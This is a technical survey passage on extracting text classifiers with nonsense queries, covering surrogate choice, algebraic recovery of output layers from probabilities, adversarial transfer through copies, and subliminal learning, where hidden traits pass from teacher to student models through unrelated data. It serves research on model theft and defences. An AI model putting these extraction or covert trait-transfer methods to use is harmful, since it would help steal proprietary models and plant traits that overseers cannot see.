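The starter word may help because it indicates the type of answer to look for. "Who" usually calls for a person and "when" for a time. *Making Neural QA as Simple as Possible but not Simpler* (2017) describes a competitive question-answering system built around a simple rule that matches the type and context of a possible answer to the question. One of the system's two main ingredients is using the question's words while processing the passage. The SQuAD recipes train a surrogate on both parts of the rule,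 since the starter suggests a type and the copied words point to places in the paragraph. The "Ottoman forces" example fits this description well, though it is only one query.

Krishna and colleagues always added the starter word and the question mark together, so their results do not show how much each contributed. They also did not test questions made from words outside the paragraph. Testing such questions would have shown the effect of the overlap on SQuAD, as testing independent pairs did on MNLI.

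The length of the paragraphs, and whether the victim had trained on them, made little difference. Switching between SQuAD's paragraph lengths and Wikipedia's changed F1 by less than two points. With jumbled questions and starter words, the surrogate matched a reference answer exactly on 78.1% of real questions when the paragraphs came from SQuAD, the victim's training data, compared with 77.1% for the WIKI recipe. Without starter words, the SQuAD paragraphs did slightly worse, at 81.08 F1. However, SQuAD's paragraphs also come from Wikipedia, so this comparison could not measure any loss from using text from another field.

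### Words from COVID-19 papers

Keskar and colleagues did test words from another field, again on MNLI. Their program generates the hypothesis first and replaces three words to make the premise, whereas Krishna and colleagues started with the premise. The order should matter little when all the words are random. The victim was RoBERTa-Large, and the surrogate started from XLMR-Large, a similar network pretrained on text in more than 100 languages.

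The surrogate reached 78.6% with words from WikiText-103 but fell to random chance with words from a collection of papers on COVID-19. The most common words in the COVID-19 collection included "influenza", "RNA" and "respiratory", while those in WikiText-103 included "television", "family" and "government". Keskar and colleagues conclude that extraction is unlikely to succeed when the queries come from a different domain than the victim's.

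It is surprising that medical words produced a useless surrogate rather than just a poor one, because moving from common words to the full list within the Wikipedia vocabulary lowered performance by less than two points. A shortage of queries cannot be the reason, since Keskar and colleagues sent about 392,000 pairs in their other runs and mention only a change of vocabulary here.

Label balance is one possible explanation. If the victim gave nearly all the COVID-19 pairs the same hard label, the surrogate would have had almost nothing to learn from and would have ended up at chance. But a training run that failed for an unrelated reason would produce the same result. Keskar and colleagues report neither the label counts nor repeated runs, and they describe the test in a single paragraph.

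They also tried to measure how closely gibberish resembles real input. They passed 1,000 real MNLI pairs and 1,000 gibberish pairs through pretrained RoBERTa and compared the resulting vectors with those of the MNLI training set. The two groups' distances to the nearest training example overlapped, which they take as a sign that random words mimic real input well enough for copying a model. Repeating the measurement with COVID-19 words would have been a good test of this idea, but they do not report doing so.

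Experiments with natural text suggest that a domain mismatch usually lowers accuracy much less. In *Killing One Bird with Two Stones*, Chen, He and colleagues (2021) copied a Yelp review classifier that was 95.6% accurate. At a query budget of 1x, the surrogate averaged 94.1% accuracy over five runs with Amazon reviews as queries and 91.1% with news articles. Word overlap with the Yelp test reviews was 52.7% for the Amazon reviews and 38.7% for the news articles. Across their tasks, Chen and colleagues found that accuracy rose with this overlap.

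With fewer queries, a domain mismatch can greatly reduce accuracy. For a classifier that sorts blog posts into ten topics, a budget of 0.5x gave 84.6% accuracy with reviews but only 32.9% with news. Doubling the number of news queries raised accuracy to 83.1%. These results cannot explain the COVID-19 result, because the queries were real texts for tasks with a single input. But they show that extraction can work despite a considerable change of domain, so the single failure on MNLI is weak support for a general rule.

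### How much task knowledge the recipes contain

Krishna and colleagues write that none of their generators assumes access to the victim's dataset or its distribution. This is true of the words in the standard queries, with one possible exception. The replacement words in the RANDOM recipe for MNLI come from the 10,000 most frequent WikiText-103 words according to the description of the procedure, but from the MNLI vocabulary according to the table of results. If the table is correct, up to three words in each pair came from the victim's dataset. The effect on accuracy was probably small, since building the whole premise from MNLI words gained less than two points over using common Wikipedia words.

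The rules for combining the words contain more task knowledge than the words do. Some of this knowledge is available to anyone, since a company has to tell its customers that the service expects a premise and a hypothesis, and any English speaker could guess that questions often begin with "who" or "when". Other choices, such as leaving out the question mark for BoolQ, come from knowing the particular datasets. The most valuable knowledge is that MNLI hypotheses tend to reuse words from their premises. Without it, someone copying the model might well send premises and hypotheses generated independently and lose more than 20 points.

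Krishna and colleagues chose the sampling method that worked best for each task in their experiments, where they scored each surrogate on real labelled examples. A copier with no labelled data could not rank the methods this way and might choose a worse one.

For a classifier, though, the copier could get some of this guidance from the victim. The copier could send a few hundred pairs from each MNLI recipe and see which recipes produce all three labels. This trial would fit within Google's monthly free allowance, but Krishna and colleagues did not test it. It would be less useful for SQuAD, where the answers are stretches of text, so there are no classes to balance.

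The sentiment task needs the least knowledge because there is no second input to construct. The copier only has to string together common words, and the surrogate still reaches 90.1%. Even these queries are less random than the noise tried on image classifiers, because a word has meaning by itself and a single pixel does not. Krishna and Papernot suggest that a closer equivalent for images would be queries assembled from small patches of natural photographs from any collection.

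## What changes when the copy starts from a different model

Most of the surrogates described so far started from the same public network as their victim, which leaves two explanations for why nonsense queries work. The surrogate may need to start from the victim's initial weights, $\theta^*$, so that it only has to learn the changes made by fine-tuning. Or it may need only a good representation of language, which many public networks could supply. If copying depended on shared weights, a company that sells a classifier could protect it by pretraining its own encoder or keeping its choice of encoder secret. Experiments that keep the queries fixed and change the surrogate's starting model help to decide between the two explanations.

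### Starting without a pretrained encoder

Krishna and colleagues trained a SQuAD surrogate without a pretrained encoder. They used QANet, a 2018 question-answering network that combines convolutions with self-attention and starts with 1.3 million random parameters. They also trained a version with GloVe, a public table that gives each word one vector based on the words that tend to appear near it. Unlike BERT, GloVe gives "bank" the same vector in every sentence.

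The table shows F1 on real questions, with the BERT-large results for comparison.

| Training inputs | Training answers | QANet | QANet with GloVe | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original SQuAD | Original | 70.6 | 79.6 | 90.6 |
| Original SQuAD | Victim's | 70.3 | 79.5 | – |
| WIKI | Victim's | 54.0 | 58.9 | 86.1 |
| RANDOM | Victim's | 43.2 | 55.9 | 79.1 |

QANet is much smaller than BERT-large, but limited capacity does not explain its low scores when it trains on nonsense queries. The same network reaches 70.6 F1 when it trains on real questions with human answers, so it has enough capacity for at least that score. Replacing the human answers with the victim's lowers F1 by only 0.3 points, to 70.3. Replacing the real inputs with random ones then lowers it to 43.2.

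Replacing the original data with random-word queries lowers BERT-large's score by 11.5 points, much less than the 27.1 points lost by QANet trained on the victim's answers. With WIKI queries, the losses are 4.5 and 16.3 points.

This comparison changes the architecture as well as the pretraining, and BERT-large has about 260 times as many parameters as QANet. A cleaner test would train BERT-large from random weights on the same queries, but Krishna and colleagues don't report one.

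The GloVe columns come closer to isolating the effect of pretraining, because the rest of the network stays the same. GloVe adds 12.7 points with RANDOM queries and 4.9 with WIKI queries. This gain can't come from sharing a starting point with the victim, because BERT learned its own vectors for word pieces.

GloVe may help most with random words because text made of them contains so little information about language. A network can learn from real paragraphs that "Tuesday" and "Friday" are similar, because they appear in similar surroundings, but it can't learn this from paragraphs where every word is surrounded by random words. This explanation is only a plausible guess, since there is just one figure per setting.

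Keskar and colleagues later summarised the QANet experiment as showing that extraction "does not succeed" when the surrogate trains from scratch. That slightly overstates the result, because QANet did learn something about answering real questions, although its score of 43.2 F1 is poor. The experiment also covers only one task, and Krishna and colleagues did not try larger query budgets with QANet, which might have helped.

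### BERT-base, BERT-large and XLNet

Google also released a smaller version of BERT, the 12-layer BERT-base. It pretrained the two versions separately, and their internal vectors have different lengths, so a surrogate of one size cannot start from the weights of the other. Krishna et al. tried all four pairings of victim and surrogate with WIKI queries. He et al. repeated the comparison on AG News, which sorts news stories into four topics, using real news text as queries.

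| Victim | Surrogate | MNLI accuracy | SQuAD F1 | AG News accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | BERT-large | 77.8% | 86.1 | 91.0% |
| BERT-base | BERT-large | 76.3% | 84.2 | 90.7% |
| BERT-base | BERT-base | 75.7% | 83.0 | 90.5% |
| BERT-large | BERT-base | 72.5% | 81.2 | 89.9% |

The order is the same on all three tasks. The two middle rows are the most informative because they have the same victim. A BERT-base surrogate that shares the victim's starting weights does slightly worse than a BERT-large surrogate that does not. If shared weights were essential, the BERT-base surrogate would do better.

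Averaged over the pairings, BERT-large surrogates beat BERT-base surrogates by about 3 points on both MNLI and SQuAD. Starting from the same model as the victim helps less, with matched pairs beating mismatched pairs by 2.35 points on MNLI and 1.85 on SQuAD. On AG News both differences are under a point, perhaps because the surrogate's pretraining has less to make up for with real news text.

The experiment with XLNet gives stronger evidence. XLNet was pretrained separately from BERT, with a different objective, and it usually does better on language tasks. Krishna and colleagues trained XLNet-large and BERT-large surrogates on answers from the same BERT-large victim for SQuAD.

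| Training data | BERT-large | XLNet-large |
|---|---|---|
| Original questions and answers | 90.6 F1 | 92.8 F1 |
| WIKI queries, BERT victim's answers | 86.1 F1 | 89.2 F1 |
| RANDOM queries, BERT victim's answers | 79.1 F1 | 80.9 F1 |

XLNet outscores BERT by 2.2 points when trained on the original data, 3.1 on WIKI queries and 1.8 on RANDOM queries. Its advantage is about the same as a surrogate as it is as an ordinary model, so any harm from the mismatch between surrogate and victim is too small to see. With WIKI queries, the XLNet surrogate comes within 1.4 points of the victim. The BERT surrogate needed ten times as many queries to do that well.

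Krishna and colleagues conclude that attackers should start from the most powerful pretrained network available and that matching the victim's is "a secondary concern". Their results support this for accuracy on real inputs, but they don't report how often the copy and the victim agree when the two start from different networks. A copy built on a stronger network could label more questions correctly while resembling the victim less.

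### Where matching matters more

He et al. also kept BERT-base as the surrogate and changed the victim. On AG News, copies of six victims (the base and large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet) scored between 89.3% and 90.5%, with the copy of BERT-base scoring highest. *Extracted BERT Model Leaks More Information than You Think!* (2022) reports the same test on Trustpilot customer reviews, where the copy of BERT-base scored lowest, at 85.15%, and the copy of XLNet-base scored highest, at 86.13%. The BERT-base victim was also the least accurate of the six, which could explain why its copy came last. With natural text as queries, guessing the victim's encoder wrong lowers the copy's score by about a point at most.

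Matching the original's model matters much more to someone who wants to use the copy to attack the original. He et al. added small typing errors to news stories, chosen to fool the copy, and counted how often the altered stories also fooled the original model. When both models were BERT-large, 59.3% did, and when both were BERT-base, 47.5% did. The rates for the mismatched BERT pairs were 37.2% and 42.7%, and those for attacks on RoBERTa and XLNet through a BERT-base copy ranged from 27.7% to 36.4%. The copies' accuracies were all within two points of one another. Some of the extra success with matched pairs may not come from copying, because two models built on the same BERT could share weaknesses anyway.

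Matching may also matter more when queries are few. *MeaeQ* tests every pairing of the base versions of BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet as victim and surrogate for a hate speech classifier, with a budget of about 957 real sentences. When the sentences were chosen from Wikipedia at random, or because the surrogate's predictions on them were uncertain, only the matched pairs did well. When the sentences were chosen to be varied and relevant to the task, surrogates did well in all the pairings. This is the best evidence that shared weights can matter, although the experiment did not use random words. It suggests that a matching start can partly make up for a small or badly chosen set of queries.

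### English gibberish and fifteen languages

In the Salesforce experiments on MNLI, Keskar and colleagues also changed only the surrogate. They trained four surrogates on their RoBERTa-Large victim's answers to English gibberish. Two started from RoBERTa, which was pretrained on English text, and two from the multilingual XLMR.

| Surrogate | Base size | Large size |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 74.8% | 84.3% |
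| XLMR | 69.0% | 78.6% |

RoBERTa-Large, the only surrogate that started from the victim's weights, beat XLMR-Large by 5.7 points. Shared weights probably don't explain this gap, because RoBERTa-Base beat XLMR-Base by 5.8 points and neither shares weights with the victim. A more likely cause of both gaps is that RoBERTa represents English better than a network of the same size that must also cover a hundred other languages. However, RoBERTa-Base does share the victim's vocabulary and pretraining recipe, which could contribute to the gaps.

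Keskar and colleagues write that the multilingual network does not "appreciably" reduce performance, which understates a loss of nearly six points. The XLMR-Large surrogate's results in other languages are more interesting. The researchers trained it only on English gibberish, then tested it on XNLI, a set of English premise and hypothesis pairs that human translators put into 14 other languages. It scored 77.0% in English, 71.8% in Spanish, 67.6% in Chinese and 64.2% in Hindi, and its lowest score was 60.3%, in Urdu. In every language except Greek, it beat an older kind of network trained on all the real MNLI data.

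The RoBERTa victim supplied only labels for English word strings, so the surrogate's ability to handle Hindi must come from XLMR's own pretraining. The surrogate learned from these labels what counts as entailment or contradiction, and this carried over to Hindi because XLMR already represented Hindi and English sentences similarly enough.

Using gibberish instead of real English data lowered scores about as much in English as in the other languages on average. Keskar and colleagues report that XLMR-Large, trained on all the real data, scores 89.1% in English and averages 80.3% in the other languages. The surrogate scores 12 points lower in English and averages 13 points lower in the others.

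They then trained the surrogate on some real English pairs with their true labels, taken from the victim's training set. They either mixed these pairs with the gibberish or used them in a second round of training.

| Training data for XLMR-Large | English | Average of the other 14 languages |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish only | 77.0% | 67.4% |
| Gibberish mixed with 5% of the real data | 84.9% | 74.6% |
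| Gibberish, then 1% of the real data | 82.9% | 73.8% |
| Gibberish, then 5% of the real data | 86.2% | 76.2% |
| Gibberish, then 10% of the real data | 87.4% | 77.2% |
| All the real data, no gibberish | 89.1% | 80.3% |

Training on 5 per cent of the real data (about 19,600 pairs) after the gibberish raised accuracy by roughly nine points, both in English and on average across the other languages. This worked better than mixing the real pairs with the gibberish.

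Keskar and colleagues do not report how XLMR-Large scores when trained on the 19,600 real pairs alone, so it is hard to tell how much the gibberish contributed to these higher scores. The real pairs may account for most of the improvement, since in the 2019 experiments BERT-large trained on a tenth of the real MNLI data beat every surrogate trained on nonsense.

### The victim's weights or a good representation

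A copy that shares weights with the victim can still fail when trained on random words, as shown by a compression experiment by Ma, Shen and colleagues (2020) in *Adversarial Self-Supervised Data-Free Distillation for Text Classification*. They had full access to fine-tuned BERT-base classifiers and built shorter networks from some of the classifiers' layers. As one baseline, they trained these shorter networks on strings of random words.

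On AG News, the original classifier was 94.2% accurate. A four-layer network made from its layers reached 93.8% when trained on real data but 78.5% when trained on random words. A six-layer network reached 94.1% with real data and 85.4% with random words. The four-layer network had a larger gap on DBPedia, a task with 14 topics, where its accuracy fell from 99.3% with real data to 77.3% with random words.

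These short networks inherited their weights from the model they were copying, but removing half or more of the layers disrupts their shared representation. Training on real text repaired this damage, unlike training on random words. Ma and colleagues also report that the results with random words were especially sensitive to which layers they kept. QANet started differently but shows the same pattern. A network that begins with a poor representation of language can improve it by training on real text, but it learns little from random words.

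At the other extreme, *MeaeQ* includes a victim, ChatGPT, whose weights the copier could not have obtained. Prompted to label sentences as hate speech or not, ChatGPT was 83.3% accurate. RoBERTa-Large, trained on ChatGPT's answers to about 1,500 selected sentences, reached 79.5%. RoBERTa-Base reached 77.4%, compared with 75.3% for a GPT-2 of similar size, even though GPT-2 is closer to ChatGPT in design. These results, which are the best of ten runs, show that a classifier can be copied by a network with a very different origin. The queries were real sentences, so the results are not direct evidence about nonsensical queries.

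Subliminal learning, by comparison, depends strongly on shared weights. A teacher model with some trait, such as a preference for one animal, produces data unrelated to the trait, and a student trained on the data picks the trait up. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) used lists of numbers as the data. When teacher and student started from the same pretrained Pythia model, 97% of students came to favour the animal more than any control student did, and the median increase in its probability among them was 35.3 percentage points. When the two models differed in both initial weights and the order of their pretraining data, 19% of students did so, with a median increase of 0.8 points.

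*Beyond Owls* (2026) reports a similar contrast for the skill of counting letters. In one set-up, a student built on the same model as its teacher gained 32.5 points after training on the teacher's answers to unrelated instructions. A student built on a different model scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control.

The classifier experiments show no drop this large. On MNLI, matched BERT pairs beat mismatched ones by an average of 2.35 points, and on SQuAD the mismatched XLNet surrogate beat the matched one. The difference probably arises because a list of numbers has no obvious connection to an animal, so the preference has to be passed on through incidental details of the teacher's output, whereas the answer to a nonsense query is a label for the task itself. Any network that represents words sensibly can relate that label to the words in the query. The mathematical accounts of this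 come next.

So the results suggest that a surrogate mainly needs a good representation of language, and that matching the victim helps less. Why matching helps is less clear, because two models built on BERT-base share an architecture and a size as well as initial weights. Tang and colleagues could separate such factors because they had several versions of Pythia that differed in only one or two respects. A similar test for nonsense queries would use a second BERT-large, pretrained on the same text from a different random start.

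The victim's pretraining may matter too. *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019) found that copying image models worked well between different pretrained architectures but less well when the victim had been designed for its task and trained from scratch. Every text victim in this section was pretrained, so the results here may not apply to text classifiers trained from scratch.

### Newer encoders

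No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to repeat these nonsense-query comparisons with newer encoders. The closest result is in *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification* (2025), which describes training ModernBERT-base, a recent successor to BERT, on the probabilities from a much larger Llama-3.2-3B classifier. The smaller model kept about 97% of the larger one's F1 on one dataset and 99% on another. But this was ordinary distillation, because the smaller model was trained on real task data and also used the true labels.

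Research on extraction has moved towards models that write text. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026), for example, compares ways of copying chat models from their written responses. If the pattern from 2019 and 2020 holds, a stronger encoder should make a better surrogate even for an old BERT victim. It is not known whether it would also narrow the gap between random words and real text. XLNet narrowed the gap between WIKI queries and the original data by about a point, but slightly widened the gap for RANDOM queries.

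## Mathematical accounts of why nonsense inputs can transfer a classifier

If a company trains only a small output layer on a public encoder and leaves the encoder's weights unchanged, anyone with the same encoder can calculate that layer from the classifier's answers, even if every query is nonsense. Zanella-Béguelin, Tople and colleagues (2021) prove this in *Grey-box Extraction of Natural Language Models* and test the attack on BERT. When the company also fine-tunes the encoder, as Krishna and colleagues did with their victim models, similar reasoning holds only approximately, for small changes to the weights.

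### Calculating the output layer

The encoder turns an input $x$ into a vector of $n$ numbers, the embedding $e(x)$. For each class $k$, the output layer has a weight vector $w_k$ and a bias $b_k$, and it computes a score, or logit:

$$z_k(x) = w_k \cdot e(x) + b_k .$$

The copier can find $e(x)$ for any text by running the public encoder, so the only unknowns for each class are the $n$ weights and the bias. If the service returned logits, each query would give one linear equation in these $n+1$ unknowns. The equations from $n+1$ queries have exactly one solution if the vectors $(1, e(x_1)), \dots, (1, e(x_{n+1}))$ are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. The leading 1 in each vector multiplies the bias.

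Take an encoder with two-number embeddings and a sentiment classifier with one logit, the score for "positive" minus the score for "negative". The copier sends three nonsense strings with embeddings $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$, and the logits are 2.5, −0.5 and 1.5. This gives

$$w_1 + b = 2.5, \qquad w_2 + b = -0.5, \qquad w_1 + w_2 + b = 1.5,$$

where $w_1$ and $w_2$ are now the two entries of a single weight vector. The only solution is $w = (2, -1)$ and $b = 0.5$. A real sentence with the embedding $(0.8, 0.3)$ then has the logit $2 \times 0.8 - 0.3 + 0.5 = 1.8$, so the copy labels it positive with a probability of 86%. The victim gives the same answer, because it has the same encoder and the same output layer.

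The output layer applies the same weights to every embedding, whether the input is a sentence or gibberish. Nonsense queries are therefore enough if their embeddings vary in every direction. If the last string had the embedding $(0.5, 0.5)$, halfway between the other two, its logit would be 1.0, the average of theirs. The copier could have predicted that logit, so it would learn nothing from the query.

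Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues prove that up to $n$ vectors drawn uniformly from an $n$-dimensional cube are linearly independent with probability 1. Fewer than $n$ vectors span a subspace with no volume, so the next random vector has zero probability of landing in it. Real embeddings don't fill a cube uniformly, and vectors that are almost dependent magnify rounding errors. The researchers therefore send extra queries and take the least-squares solution.

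Earlier attacks of this kind worked out each weight by changing one input coordinate at a time. An attacker can't easily do that to a text classifier, because they would have to find a string with a particular embedding. Here the attacker only needs to know the embeddings, not to choose them.

Services usually return probabilities instead of logits. Softmax gives $\log p_k = z_k - \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$, and the sum is the same for every class, so it disappears when the copier subtracts one log probability from another:

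$$\log p_k(x) - \log p_1(x) = (w_k - w_1)\cdot e(x) + (b_k - b_1).$$

The copier can solve for these differences but not for the weights themselves, and the differences are enough to make a perfect copy. The copier sets the weights and bias of class 1 to zero and uses the differences for the other classes. The copy's logits for an input are then all lower than the victim's by the same amount, $w_1 \cdot e(x) + b_1$, which leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. In the example, the copier could have recovered the same three logits from the probabilities 92.4%, 37.8% and 81.8%.

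The number of queries needed does not depend on the number of classes. BERT-base has 768-dimensional embeddings, so 769 queries can be enough, well within Google's monthly allowance of 5,000 free units. The method needs probabilities because a hard label only identifies the largest logit and gives no equation to solve. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues expect that rounding the probabilities or adding noise to them could also hinder the attack, but leave this to future work.

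### Tests with frozen and fine-tuned encoders

Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues built victim classifiers for SST-2 and MNLI from BERT-base and from BERT-small, a four-layer version with 512-dimensional embeddings. When they kept the encoder frozen, 769 queries for BERT-base and 513 for BERT-small gave copies that agreed with the SST-2 victims 100% of the time. They also reached 100% agreement on MNLI, using twice as many queries as the embedding has dimensions. These queries were real text from the tasks' test sets. By the argument above, random strings should work equally well if their embeddings vary enough.

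The frozen victims were so inaccurate, however, that an attacker would have little reason to copy them. The BERT-base sentiment classifier was 75% accurate with a frozen encoder and 91% with a fine-tuned one. On MNLI, accuracy was 43% with a frozen encoder, ten points above random guessing, and 83% with a fine-tuned one.

With a fine-tuned victim, the copier has to approximate the victim's embeddings with those of the public encoder. Agreement fell as the researchers raised the encoder's learning rate, which lets fine-tuning change the encoder more. The table shows agreement at the highest learning rate they used, with 1,536 queries for BERT-base and 1,024 for BERT-small. The random queries were nonsensical strings, or pairs of strings for MNLI.

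| Victim | Task queries: agreement on real text | Task queries: agreement on random text | Random queries: agreement on real text | Random queries: agreement on random text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, BERT-base | 81% | 89% | 63% | 90% |
| SST-2, BERT-small | 74% | 76% | 67% | 86% |
| MNLI, BERT-base | 41% | 21% | 36% | 74% |
| MNLI, BERT-small | 48% | 39% | 33% | 88% |

Random queries produced copies that agreed well with the victim on more random text but poorly on real text. On MNLI, agreement on real pairs was close to the one-third expected from guessing. Copies probably transfer poorly to real text because the calculated layer has to compensate for the changes that fine-tuning made to the encoder. Least squares finds the best correction for the query strings, but that correction may not work for real sentences. The high agreement on random MNLI pairs may also be weak evidence of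 a good copy. Krishna and colleagues found that their victim rarely predicted "entailment" for pairs with few words in common, and if most random pairs receive one label, a copy can score well by repeating it.

More task queries helped, but not enough on MNLI. For BERT-base, 1,821 real sentences raised agreement on SST-2 to 83%, while 3,456 real pairs raised it only to 44% on MNLI. The frozen victims' own accuracy helps explain the difference. A linear layer can predict sentiment fairly well from the public encoder's embeddings, but it can apparently use little in them to relate a premise to a hypothesis. Copying a good MNLI classifier therefore requires changing the encoder, as Krishna and colleagues did when they fine-tuned their surrogates. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues also combine the two approaches, fine-tuning a surrogate and then recalculating its last layer, which adds a few points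 at most.

The SQuAD surrogates from 2019 agreed with their victim more on real questions than on new nonsense, the opposite of these algebraic copies. The task, query budget and method all differed, but the contrast fits the idea that a surrogate trained on nonsense handles real text well only if training can adjust the encoder as well as the last layer.

### One step from the same starting point

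A network's outputs change almost linearly with its encoder's weights when the change in the weights is small enough, though not in general. Let $J(x)$ be the matrix of derivatives of the logits for input $x$ with respect to all the weights, taken at a starting point $\theta_0$. Moving the weights by $\Delta$ then changes the logits by about $J(x)\Delta$.

This approximation leads to a theorem about subliminal learning, the transfer of a trait from teacher to student through unrelated data. Cloud and colleagues published the theorem in 2025, and Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, restate its core. Teacher and student start from the same weights $\theta_0$, and training moves the teacher to $\theta_0 + \Delta$. The student then takes one gradient step of size $\eta$ to reduce half the squared difference between its logits and the teacher's on some input $x$. Since the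 difference is about $J(x)\Delta$, the student's weights move by

$$\delta \approx \eta\, J(x)^{\top} J(x)\,\Delta .$$

The inner product of this step with the teacher's movement is

$$\Delta \cdot \delta \approx \eta\, \lVert J(x)\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0 .$$

A squared length can't be negative, so to this approximation the step never points away from the teacher. If $J(x)\Delta$ is not zero, a small enough step moves the student's weights closer to the teacher's. The same holds for cross-entropy on soft labels, which puts another matrix between $J(x)^{\top}$ and $J(x)$ but still gives an inner product that can't be negative.

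The result also covers performance on real data if the teacher's training consisted of a single small gradient step. Let $L$ be the teacher's loss on its real training examples and $\eta_T$ the size of its step, so that $\Delta = -\eta_T \nabla L$. The student's step then changes $L$ by about

$$\nabla L \cdot \delta \approx -\frac{\eta}{\eta_T}\,\lVert J(x)\Delta \rVert^2 \le 0 .$$

So the student's loss on the real examples does not rise, even though the student has seen none of them. The input $x$ could be a sentence, a string of random words or an image of noise.

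A surrogate that starts from the same public BERT as the victim only partly meets the theorem's condition. Both encoders start from the weights $\theta^*$, but each model's output layer starts from its own random values. These values affect how an error in the answer changes the encoder, so the theorem does not strictly apply even when the copier has guessed the right encoder.

Shared starting weights do not guarantee much learning either, since $J(x)\Delta$ can be zero or very small. Zhang and Chen show this with small image classifiers that label both handwritten digits and clothing. They trained a teacher to swap the labels for trousers and sandals, then trained a student, from the same starting weights, to match the teacher's digit outputs on images of digits. Convolutional students learned almost none of the swap, while narrow fully connected students made the swap at about 41% of the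 teacher's rate.

For a whole set of queries, Zhang and Chen calculate the part of the teacher's movement that a student could reconstruct from the answers. If $J$ now stacks the derivatives for all the queries, that part is

$$\Delta_{\text{pub}} = J^{\top}\left(JJ^{\top} + \lambda I\right)^{-1} J\,\Delta ,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ is a tiny number that keeps the calculation stable. As $\lambda$ shrinks to zero, the formula becomes a projection onto the directions in which some answer changes. It plays the same role here as linear independence did for the frozen encoder, because a change in the weights that affects no answer is impossible to recover.

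A two-class soft label contains one independent number, so the 67,349 sentiment queries at 1x can fix at most 67,349 directions in BERT-large's weight space, which has about 340 million dimensions. That is about 0.02% of them, so the copier cannot recover the victim's weights this way. A useful copy only needs the directions that affect answers to real sentences, and whether nonsense queries fix those depends on how the network relates nonsense to real sentences.

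### How an update on nonsense changes a real prediction

Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, study this relation by tracking predictions instead of distances between weights. Their formula connects one set of outputs on a synthetic input to a different set on a real input. In model extraction both are the task's own outputs, which makes it simpler. Let $x_u$ be a nonsense query and $x_o$ a real sentence. After one small step on the victim's soft label for $x_u$, the surrogate's logits for $x_o$ change by about

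$$\Delta z(x_o) \approx \eta\, K(x_o, x_u)\,\big[g_T(x_u) - g'_T(x_u)\big], \qquad K(x_o, x_u) = J(x_o)\,J(x_u)^{\top} .$$

The bracket contains the difference between the victim's and the surrogate's probabilities on the nonsense input $x_u$. The kernel $K$ measures how similar the surrogate's gradients on $x_u$ and the real input $x_o$ are at its current weights. Correcting the surrogate's answer on $x_u$ therefore also changes its prediction on $x_o$, unless the two gradients are orthogonal.

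With a frozen encoder and one logit, the gradient for an input is $(1, e(x))$, so the kernel is $1 + e(x_o)\cdot e(x_u)$. In the example, we can start the surrogate's output layer at zero and use a step size of 0.1, with half the squared difference between logits as the loss. The victim's logit for the string at $(1,0)$ is 2.5 and the surrogate's is 0. The kernel between this string and the real sentence at $(0.8, 0.3)$ is 1.8, so a step on the string raises the surrogate's logit for the sentence by $0.1 \times 2.5 \times 1.8 = 0.45$, towards the correct value, which is also 1.8.

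The next step, on the string at $(0,1)$, lowers the sentence's logit to 0.35, further from the correct value. Yet the surrogate's weights move slightly closer to the victim's, from a distance of 2.03 to 2.01. A single update on nonsense can worsen the prediction for a real sentence while improving the copy overall. If training keeps cycling through the three strings, the surrogate eventually reaches the victim's exact weights.

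In this linear example, the surrogate could have started from any weights because the gradients are the same everywhere. In a deep network, the gradients depend on the weights, and a pretrained encoder starts with useful weights. An update on a random string containing "dreadful" should affect a real sentence containing "awful" if the encoder gives the two words similar vectors. The formula uses only the surrogate's kernel, so a different pretrained encoder can work as well as the victim's. This is consistent with XLNet's success as a surrogate for a BERT victim and with QANet's poor results on random words. Nobody in this literature has measured the kernel for BERT on random-word queries, so this explanation is an inference.

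Li and colleagues also tested their theory on a small network trained to classify handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard image collection. This teacher network had ten outputs for the digits and extra "ghost" outputs that received no training. A student learned to match only the ghost outputs, on images of pure noise. When it started from the teacher's initial weights, it classified 75.16% of real digits correctly. Accuracy was still 73.11% when the researchers froze the output layers and trained only the shared layers below them. Training only the ghost output layer left the student at chance.

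They also report that the student learned more from noise than from real digits. They attribute this to noise producing varied activity throughout the network, while real digits activate fewer directions and so give less information about how the teacher changed. A similar test used the language model Qwen2.5-7B, with a teacher that had a hidden preference for cats. After training on the teacher's answers, students chose "cat" as their favourite animal 90.8% of the time when the prompts were random numbers, 63.1% when they were gibberish and 34.3% when they were medical questions. Without the biased teacher, the rate was about 3%.

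The result for medical questions resembles Keskar and colleagues' finding that a COVID-19 vocabulary produced a useless surrogate. A narrow vocabulary might exercise too few directions in both cases, although the medical prompts only weakened transfer. The theory's broader prediction that noise beats structured data does not match the extraction experiments. Queries built from Wikipedia text beat random words on every task and at every budget where Krishna and colleagues reported both. A possible explanation is that a student matching ghost outputs has to reconstruct the teacher's changes from indirect signs, so broad coverage helps. A copier sees the victim's answers on the task itself, and answers about realistic text are more directly useful for labelling real sentences.

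### The dispute over shared initialization

Li and colleagues call a shared starting point a strict prerequisite for subliminal learning. In their digit experiment, a student that started from different weights than its teacher scored 9.52%, no better than guessing. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, reach the same conclusion for language models. They argue that a trait changes the teacher's lists of numbers through accidental connections in its weights, so only a student with the same connections can acquire the trait from those lists. When they added random noise to a model's weights and used the same noisy model as both teacher and student, transfer became 1.9 times stronger in Gemma and 1.3 times stronger in Llama. This supports the role of accidental connections, but it does not test whether teacher and student must match, because they still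 matched in this experiment.

Tang and colleagues varied how closely the teacher and student matched. They found statistically significant transfer in every condition, including between different architectures, though it was far weaker when the models differed. Their further comparisons show that a matching pair shares more than its initial weights. In Pythia, when teacher and student had the same initial weights but saw their pretraining data in different orders, 47% of students favoured the animal more than any control did, with a median increase of 6.0 percentage points among those students. When only the initial weights differed, the figures were 16% and 1.9 points. In the OLMo models, sharing initial weights made no clear difference once the pretraining data differed, with a median increase of 2.1 points with shared weights and 2.5 without.

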